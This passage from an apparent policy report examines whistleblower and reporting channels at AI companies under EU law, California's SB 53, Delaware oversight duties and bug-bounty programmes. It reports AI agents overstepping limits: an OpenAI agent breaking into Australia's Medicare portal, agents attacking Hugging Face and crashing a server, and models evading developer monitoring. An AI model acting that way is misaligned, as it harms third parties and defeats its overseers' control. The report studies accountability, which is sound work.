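The report also has to concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive covers. Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Directive to breaches of that Act since August 2026. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. But it mostly regulates models on the EU market, and a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it. An engineer in Dublin might still argue that her company was about to release such a model untested, because the Directive covers reasonable suspicions of breaches that are very likely to occur.

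Penalties for having no channel vary widely between countries. Germany imposes fines of up to €20,000. Ireland, where several AI companies have their European headquarters, has made it a criminal offence to have no channel.

### One report on two timetables

Suppose the engineer reports the missing test on Monday 1 February 2027. In one case she is a covered employee in San Francisco, and in the other she works for the same company's Dublin subsidiary, which has more than 50 workers. Assume the missing test counts as a breach in both places.

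| Date | San Francisco, under SB 53 | Dublin, under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | She reports anonymously | She reports by name, unless the company accepts anonymous reports |
| 8 February | No acknowledgement due | Last day for the acknowledgement |
| About 1 March | First monthly update | Nothing due |
| 31 March | Officers and directors see the report, if the company shares reports at the end of each quarter | Nothing due, and no duty to tell the board |
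| About 1 April and 1 May | Second and third updates | Nothing due |
| 8 May | Nothing due | Last day for feedback, if the company took the full seven days to acknowledge |
| 30 June | Latest date for officers and directors to see the report, on a loose reading | Nothing due |

The June date comes from SB 53's phrase "at least once each quarter." A company that shared its reports in January, just before the engineer's arrived, might be allowed to wait until the end of June to share again. Under a stricter reading, it would have to share her report before the end of March.

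The San Francisco engineer hears from the company more often than the Dublin engineer, but SB 53 requires updates only on the status of the investigation and the actions taken. Feedback under the Directive must cover what the company has done or plans to do, and why. Neither law requires the company to tell the engineer the final outcome, although the Directive does require a public authority to tell people the outcome of an investigation that their report led to.

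By 8 May, her colleagues could have been using the model for 105 days, nine before her report and 96 after it, even if both companies had met every deadline.

SB 53 sets a much shorter deadline for critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The company must report such deception to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that skipped its test for evading monitoring is less likely to find the deception and have to report it.

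### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The AI Act's Code of Practice treats reporting channels as evidence of a healthy risk culture. Its examples include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, channels that staff actively use, and appropriate action on their reports. It also suggests telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making the policy easy to find, for example by publishing it. A company could promote a healthy risk culture in other ways, but the European Commission asks whether staff use the channels and what results from their reports, which neither SB 53 nor the Directive does.

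A less noticed part of the Code may help the engineer more. Once signatories have a model on the market, they must assess at least every 12 months whether they have followed their own safety framework, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe they have materially failed to follow it. The assessment must include every breach and the reasons for it. If the company might breach the framework again, it must make a plan to put things right. A credible internal report of a skipped test could supply grounds for an early assessment. The company would then have to explain the omission in writing, even if the compliance team had already closed the case.

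The Code also separates safety oversight from product development. A company meets most of the conditions for being presumed to comply with the Code's rule on responsibilities if it assigns oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and monitoring to an executive who doesn't run research or products. Meta's planned protocols would instead send reports to its Chief AI Officer, among others.

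The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed the Code. A signatory that ignored its staff's reports would find it harder to show the Commission that it complied with the AI Act, but the Code gives those staff no rights they can enforce.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and companies that plan to list

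Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, had warned its chairman in 2001 about the company's accounts. He passed her concerns to a law firm that had worked on some of the transactions.

Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. Anyone can complain, but the committee has to provide a confidential, anonymous channel only for employees. All the committee's members must be independent directors, although a newly listed company has up to a year to arrange this. The committee can hire advisers at the company's expense. The law sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint and gives the person who made it no right to a reply.

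Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are already subject to section 301. Anthropic has filed for an initial public offering, and Not For Private Gain cite reports that OpenAI plans one in 2027 or sooner. Listing would bring both companies under the section. A missing safety test is not itself an accounting matter, but it could lead to one. For example, if a company's models had attacked another business and finance staff left a probable liability for the damage out of the accounts, an employee who knew could report the omission to the audit committee.

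Section 301 will probably affect safety reports indirectly. Companies tend to run a single hotline for all complaints, so a safety report may enter a system that independent directors supervise. But section 301 doesn't require the audit committee to read safety reports, and a company could keep them out of that system.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware's duty of oversight isn't limited to particular subjects, so it can cover safety directly. It is usually called the *Caremark* duty, after *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Supreme Court settled the modern test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach the duty by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps the board informed, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it or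 respond to warnings.

For years almost every such claim failed. Then the same court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. Listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings to it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed directors on operations. The court thought neither point showed that the board itself had tried to monitor safety. It called food safety "mission critical" because a company with one product depends on that product being safe to eat.

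Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue claims that Boeing's directors had failed to set up board oversight of aircraft safety and had ignored warning signs. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. According to the complaint, directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The shareholders also alleged that employees' safety complaints reached managers but had no route to the board. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and the company agreed to an ombudsperson programme through which employees who did certification work on behalf of the aviation regulator could raise concerns.

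Both rulings allowed a lawsuit to continue, but neither found a director liable, and the companies settled before trial. Shareholders usually lose well before trial because they must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty. Even serious carelessness isn't enough. Shareholders must also plead specific facts before they can question anyone, so they depend heavily on minutes and board papers. Delaware narrowed their right to inspect company records in 2025. Because they are suing on the company's behalf, they must first show that its board could not fairly decide whether to bring the claim.

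SolarWinds makes these cases harder to apply to AI. Hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems in 2020. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack, even though it was central to the business. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, which was enough to show some effort, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for overlooking illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk.

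Model safety is probably mission critical at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses consist almost entirely of AI models. Until recently, a company that skipped its own safety test had usually just taken a business risk. SB 53 can make skipping the test illegal, which brings the engineer's discovery closer to the Blue Bell and Boeing cases. If directors read in one of the quarterly reports that a promised test was missing and left the model in use, shareholders could later use the report to show what the directors knew. Shareholders would still need to show some harm to the company, so a lawsuit is likely only after something has gone badly wrong.

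A board that took the duty seriously would give a committee explicit responsibility for model safety and put the subject on its agenda at fixed intervals. It would tell managers which events they must report between meetings, and ensure that some employee reports reach the committee without passing through the managers concerned. Delaware courts would probably accept much less. The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have a version of the duty too, and must watch for problems in their own areas and report serious ones upward. That could apply to a head of safety who kept the engineer's report to himself.

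### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's directors have additional obligations. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders.

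The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models, and it can demand safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and he recalled no pushback.

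A claim that OpenAI's directors have no safety oversight system would therefore probably fail, but a claim that they ignored warnings would depend on what they knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents that should have been isolated were communicating. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

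OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. If nobody did, its members can't have consciously ignored them, and shareholders would have to argue instead that the reporting system barely existed, as at Blue Bell. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that this would be hard to argue when a committee exists and does some work.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that a committee of part-time directors can supervise OpenAI, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help. It criticizes the restructuring and relies on public information, so OpenAI may have support staff that it missed. Its concern about independence is easier to check. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board in September 2026. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only the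 nonprofit, and OpenAI had not yet named one.

The committee's powers may not cover the engineer's concern. The agreements refer to halting releases, but her colleagues are using the model inside the company. The committee also has a right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, which might cover internal use, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines that right.

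Her report might not reach Kolter, the committee's chair, either. SB 53 requires the company to share reports with its officers and directors, and he isn't a director of the corporation that develops the models. The restructuring agreements entitle him to observe that corporation's board meetings, so he would hear about her report if the directors discussed it there. But the company could comply with SB 53 by emailing the quarterly reports to its directors, without sending them to him.

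## How outsiders can report a concern to an AI company

People with no working relationship to an AI company can usually find somewhere to report a flaw in its products. It is harder for them to report the company's own conduct, and the company rarely has to reply.

Suppose a university researcher finds that a released model evades monitoring in his experiments. The engineer's missing test was supposed to check for this behaviour, but the researcher doesn't know about her or the test. He has only his results and wants the company to look at them.

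### Bug bounties and content forms

A vulnerability disclosure programme tells outsiders how to report security flaws, and a bug bounty also pays them for their reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme and 36% had no channel. Among companies that supply the underlying models, only 8% had no channel.

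Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned flaws specific to AI. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, accepted reports of them. Google's stated reasons for not accepting them were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Those are decent reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they are weaker grounds for refusing reports of jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon.

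OpenAI has several routes for reporting concerns, each with its own exclusions. In a 2024 version of its security bounty terms, OpenAI promised to send a first response promptly and to fix confirmed flaws in a timely manner. Its *CVE assignment policy*, which covers the public identification numbers given to software flaws, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour, and directs people to separate channels for those.

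In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for some issues that its security programme excludes (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI runs private bounties for particular dangers. In one of these, OpenAI asked approved applicants to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025).

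OpenAI's public safety bounty pays up to $7,500 at the company's discretion, according to SecurityWeek. The announcement sets no deadline for a reply. A researcher who finds that a model evades monitoring in a laboratory might get his report accepted under a clause for other flaws, which OpenAI considers case by case. But he would need to show a direct path to user harm and a specific fix, and he may not be able to show either.

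Ordinary users can report harmful output through OpenAI's content form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared that form with 11 other systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It found that OpenAI's form did not allow anonymous reports and had no provision for sharing reports with other organisations. Anthropic's vulnerability form allowed anonymity, but its model safety bounty was invitation-only. Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack through its AI bounty and sent complaints about content elsewhere.

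All these forms are for reporting problems with a product. A campaign group that suspects a company of skipping safety tests has no affected model version to enter, so it would probably do better to write to the company's leadership, as AIWI did.

### Safe harbours for research

The researcher may also fear retaliation from the company. Bommasani and colleagues write that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so anyone who tests a model risks losing their account or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for protection from these risks.

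*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from legal action if the researcher followed established disclosure practices. A technical safe harbour would stop the company from closing the researcher's account. The most important condition was that companies should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw the protection after reading it.

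Safe harbours have since become fairly common in policies that mention AI. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of these policies, compared with 18% of the others. OpenAI's security bounty includes one, but only for vulnerability research that follows its guidelines. A researcher who studies jailbreaks outside an approved programme may therefore have no protection. An AI company also cannot waive anyone else's rights, so a safe harbour would not help a researcher whose experiment damaged another business's website.

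Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California create safe harbours for researchers, but legislators did not include one in SB 53. Researchers there therefore still depend on what each company promises.

### Sending one report to many companies

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice in software security, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw and allows time for a fix before telling the public. The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to act. Research cited by Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure greatly sped up companies' software repairs.

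Coordinated disclosure is harder to apply to AI. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher may need to tell several companies. Users often can't see which version of a model they are using, and a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after an update. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a version that would cover flaws in machine-learning models generally, including those that aren't security vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended coordination centres that would pass on reports by subject. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about one of its Llama models, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

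Longpre and colleagues built a similar working system after consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone reporting a concern fills in as few as six fields and chooses who receives the report, which can include several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The system doesn't store the report unless the person chooses to send it. Sending one report to several recipients would save researchers a lot of form-filling. It would also make it harder for a company to keep a report to itself when the problem affects its competitors too. The survey found little evidence that developers now share such reports with one another.

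The system has not yet shown that it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It also leaves each recipient free to ignore what arrives.

### California's public portal

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a mechanism through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state without going through the company. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal, which accepts confidential reports from the public and from developers. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

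Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from AI developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. The law doesn't entitle members of the public to an acknowledgement or an outcome. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office can share them with other authorities. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so a report from the public may be left out if the office never reviews it.

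His report would probably not qualify anyway. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The kind that covers evading monitoring applies only to the developer's own monitoring, and he was using his own. The engineer's missing test isn't an incident, so an outsider who learned of it could not properly report it through the portal. He could write to the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, but the law sets up no procedure for such letters.

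SB 53 also requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact the company. An email address would probably be enough, and the law doesn't require the company to reply.

### Complaints under European law

Several laws require channels for reporting security flaws. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have disclosure processes, and that the Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. In the United States, federal IT contractors must have a vulnerability disclosure policy. These rules help someone who has found a way to steal data from an AI product, but probably not someone whose only concern is that a model behaves dangerously.

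Supply-chain laws give outsiders a stronger right to be heard, but mostly on subjects other than AI safety. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act of 2021 requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany to run a complaints procedure that is open to outsiders. The company must acknowledge each complaint and discuss the facts with the complainant. The complaint must concern human rights or environmental risks that the act covers, such as forced labour or unsafe working conditions. Someone paid to label disturbing training data for an AI company's supplier might have a case, but a researcher reporting an AI safety concern almost certainly would not. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have too few employees in Germany for the act to apply, although a larger group such as Google or Microsoft might be covered. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to replace the act with a law based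 on the EU's equivalent.

The EU equivalent, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, also includes a complaints procedure for human rights and environmental harm. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the directive to much larger companies and delay its application until July 2029. Neither law was written to address model safety, and a complaint about an AI system would have to identify a human rights harm that the law covers.

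Bommasani and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives people a right to complain about breaches of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. But outsiders may struggle to tell when a company has breached the Act, because the evidence is usually inside the company.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without the affected government agency knowing. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released in November to reconstruct what followed.

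| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
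| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government described the impact as low.

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was more contrite at the October hearing, where he said, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

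OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the breach sooner. SB 53's 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and this breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The agent got past Medicare's controls, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI would normally have reported it to California's emergency office, not to Australia. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and a government taskforce is considering whether OpenAI's agent broke it, but that prohibition doesn't set a deadline for reporting an intrusion. Officials wrote in a briefing for their minister that the breach had no regulatory implications.

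Australia's data breach rules were not much help either, because they concern personal information, which the agent apparently did not obtain. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency acknowledged in its plans that it also had no legal power to make other organisations share information about a breach, even one that affected credentials it had issued. Auditors found that the agency itself had taken at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator.

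OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* explains how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, and one of its principles is to respect the recipient's process for receiving reports. This may be why OpenAI sent its email, which described a "security vulnerability", to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. That would have been a sensible place for a researcher to report a bug, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used one. The email sat unread for about 35 hours.

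Services Australia had no obvious channel for contacting OpenAI. OpenAI's bounties are for flaws in its products, not for organisations whose servers its agents are attacking. Once the agency understood the email, Australia's signals intelligence service contacted OpenAI's local team and helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security staff in San Francisco, set for five days later. A small business would not have had that help. But a better channel would have made no difference before September, because Services Australia had not detected the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

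OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately, and says it has informed more than 100 worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If Australia had required notice within 15 days of discovery, as California does for critical incidents, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The breach would still have been 69 days old by then, because OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice what its agent had done.

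## Evidence on whether internal channels work

Nobody has published a measure of how often an AI company fixes a safety problem after an employee reports it internally. Researchers know more about large companies in general. Most answer their hotlines, and companies whose staff use them more tend to face fewer lawsuits. But most people who eventually took their employers to court say the company ignored their first warning. Both findings can be true because the studies cover different people.

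### Whether anyone answers

Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested corporate hotlines by submitting four invented inquiries to nearly all of a random sample of 250 large American companies. The inquiries concerned a possible bribe, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination. Each described something that might be misconduct and asked what to do.

About 90% of the companies replied within two weeks, but a fifth had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that didn't work. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, describes an "anonymous" hotline that accepted emails only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered told Soltes he had the wrong number, and later used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

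The replies varied in quality. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who could influence zoning decisions wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school. Most companies asked for more information. Forty-six gave a direct yes or no, in almost equal numbers.

Soltes sent nothing after the first inquiry, so he couldn't see whether a company would have fixed anything. He also chose large companies, which are more likely to have compliance departments, so his results probably overstate how well hotlines work across all listed companies.

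A hotline can work well even if the company doesn't properly investigate the reports it receives. The hotline at ADT, a home security company, received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. A manager quoted by Soltes said nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to a single scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

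### What the number of reports means

A company that receives few reports may have few problems, or its staff may not know about the hotline or trust it. Soltes mentions 21st Century Fox, which was accused of ignoring a television host's conduct. The company responded that no employee had ever reported misconduct by him on its anonymous hotline. Several people familiar with the company said that nobody there talked about having a hotline. Fox said the hotline had existed for more than a decade, but that the company had only recently begun to highlight it to employees.

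Suppose staff at one company notice 100 problems and report five, while staff at another notice 40 and report 20. The second company receives four times as many reports, although its staff noticed fewer than half as many problems. Its managers learn of half the problems noticed, compared with one in twenty at the first company.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. In an earlier version of the work, described in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a fairly large step up from the average, was associated with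 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier internal use was associated with more reports to regulators.

This is a correlation, and good management could explain much of it. A well-run company may both promote its hotline and avoid breaking the law. The study controlled for some differences between companies, but those that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Every company in the sample was a client of NAVEX, which sells hotline systems and supplied the data.

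The reports also had little to do with anything like AI safety. Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of them, workplace safety 8.1% and accounting 0.7%. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for concerns like the engineer's, because nobody outside the company would know about the missing test and sue over it.

A high number of reports can still be a bad sign. If safety reports doubled in the month after a launch, the most likely reason would be that more had gone wrong. But a target of zero reports is worse, because a company can reach it by not publicizing the hotline. Stubben and Welch wrote in NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that compliance officers had told them of many leadership teams with that goal.

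### Who detects fraud, and what happens to them

Employees often know about wrongdoing before auditors and regulators do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

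The sample contains only frauds that became public and led to a shareholder lawsuit. If a hotline caught a fraud early and the company stopped it, the case probably never entered the data. The data also omit some internal warnings that failed. Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the company, because they were looking for whoever started the public scandal.

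One study found that 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. That figure comes from only 17 people, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos noted in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021).

Dey and colleagues had a much larger sample, of more than 5,000 lawsuits in which private individuals accused companies of defrauding the US government. According to the employees who sued, most companies had ignored the problem when they raised it, and only 6% had opened an internal investigation. Companies fired the employee in more than a third of cases and did not retaliate in 21%.

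The long-term financial damage was smaller than those figures might suggest. Whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6% lower than those of comparable colleagues, or about $6,500 a year, though the researchers had to estimate income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. A whistleblower could also expect a reward of about $140,000. The engineer could expect no similar reward unless her report also exposed fraud covered by a reward programme.

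The 6% comes from a sample in which everyone sued, so it is not the share of all internal reports that companies investigate. Employees whose company had fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue. People suing an employer also have an interest in making its response look as bad as possible.

Many whistleblowers never try an internal channel. In a 2019 version of the Dey paper, only half of those who sued had reported internally before going to the government, and internal reporting was less common at companies with weaker governance. AIWI cites a 2021 SEC statement that about three-quarters of the people it rewarded had first raised the matter at work. Both figures leave out anyone who got a satisfactory answer internally and went no further.

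A case at General Motors is a closer comparison for a skipped safety test than fraud is. Courtland Kelley, a quality inspector there, reported product safety concerns to his managers. According to Transparency International's *Blowing the whistle for corporate success*, the company sidelined him, and other safety inspectors became afraid to speak out. In 2014 General Motors came under investigation over a defect that employees had known about and that was blamed for 124 deaths. Mishandling one report can deter many later ones, and a count of reports won't include the ones that employees never made.

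### What staff at AI companies know and trust

Evidence from AI companies is limited. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies, including contractors, and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. It also found that staff suspected reporting a concern would achieve nothing, or would even be a trap that made their working lives harder.

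One person who answered AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable asking about reporting procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, employees at that company could not learn how the channel worked without their managers finding out.

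AIWI doesn't give a sample size or explain how it recruited people, so "a large share" could mean most of a hundred interviewees or most of ten. AIWI exists to support whistleblowers, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to it. The most frightened staff may talk to nobody, which would make the findings understate distrust. The findings are good evidence that some staff distrust their channels, but they can't show how many do, or whether Anthropic's staff trust theirs more than OpenAI's do.

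### Named cases

AIWI has also reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them. Six involve people who gave their names, at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Tesla. AIWI reports that all six tried internal channels before going outside, and that every company changed something as a result. It relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side. The claim that all six tried internal channels first looks doubtful for Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists the channels in his case as public and regulatory.

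In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped to lead Google's work on AI ethics, wrote a paper with several co-authors about the risks of large language models. The internal channel in this case was Google's ordinary review of research before publication. Her manager approved the paper, but executives then blocked it. Gebru objected, and her employment ended soon afterwards. AIWI describes this as a dismissal, while Google said she had resigned. An open letter supporting her gathered 7,000 signatures, Congress made a formal inquiry, and Google reorganised its AI ethics work.

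Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found that Copilot Designer, an image generator the company was already selling, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. By his own account, he reported this inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the supplier of the underlying model. He heard nothing back and published an open letter, which Microsoft's lawyers told him to remove. He then wrote to members of Congress and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to AIWI, Microsoft updated some of the product's safety features but never took it off the market, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

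Gebru and Jones easily found someone to report their concerns to. Gebru's manager agreed with her but could be overruled, and Microsoft referred Jones to another company. A better hotline might not have helped either of them, because those they told first were unable or unwilling to resolve the concerns.

Cases like these can't show how often internal channels succeed. If 100 employees each reported a safety problem and one of them later went to a newspaper, the public would see one named whistleblower whether the company had fixed the other 99 problems or had fixed only one and the other 98 employees had given up. AIWI's finding that every company changed something has a similar weakness, because a disclosure that changed nothing is less likely to become well known.

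The other 16 cases that AIWI published reached the public through journalists' anonymous sources. AIWI concluded that in each one the internal channel was missing, inadequate or part of the problem. But an employee who got a good answer from a compliance team would rarely have gone to a journalist, so this sample would mostly leave out cases where the internal channel worked.

### Figures that would let outsiders judge a channel

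A company has the information that these studies lack, including how many people reported something, what it did about each report and whether those people still work there. Level 2 of AIWI's openness scale covers most of the figures below. It would also help to know how long reports take to close and what share investigators substantiate, meaning that they confirm the facts.

| Figure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
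|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by subject | Whether staff use the channel for safety concerns | A single total may consist mostly of personnel complaints |
| Share of reports made anonymously | Whether staff trust the company with their names | A low share may mean that staff doubt the anonymity |
| Time to first reply and to closure | Whether reports stall | A company can close reports quickly by not investigating them |
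| Share substantiated | Whether investigators ever agree with the person reporting | The company decides what counts |
| Corrections made | Whether anything changed | The company may describe only its successes |
| Retaliation claims, and the share of reporters who have since left | What reporting costs people | Some leave for other reasons, and some never complain |
| Staff awareness and trust, from anonymous surveys | Why a count is high or low | Distrustful staff may not answer |

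The share of reports substantiated would be especially hard to interpret for safety concerns. If an OpenAI engineer correctly reported that a test was missing, the compliance team could still record her report as unsubstantiated if it decided that someone with the authority to accept the risk had knowingly done so. It would be more useful to publish how many reports concerned a promised test or safeguard, and in how many of those cases the company then ran the test or put the safeguard in place. A company with few safety reports a year might have to combine several years of figures to avoid identifying anyone.

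According to AIWI's ratings, no frontier AI company publishes such figures. Anthropic's informal disclosures and Microsoft's general statistics don't fill the gap.

Outsiders could test internal channels themselves instead of waiting for companies to publish data. Soltes suggests that the FBI call corporate hotlines, as he did, before prosecutors give a company credit for having one. A regulator could send an AI company's hotline a test report about a missing evaluation and check whether anyone replied with a sensible question.

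## Which disclosures the law protects from retaliation

Whistleblower laws limit American employers' general freedom to dismiss staff, but each law has conditions. Suppose the engineer reports the missing test and her manager dismisses her three weeks later. To assess her case, her lawyer would check whether the law covers someone in her job, whether she believed what it requires, whether it protects reports to the person she told, what it forbids the employer to do, and what each side must prove. She could have excellent evidence of a serious danger and still lose because she reported it to someone the law doesn't cover.

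### Reporting a broken law in California

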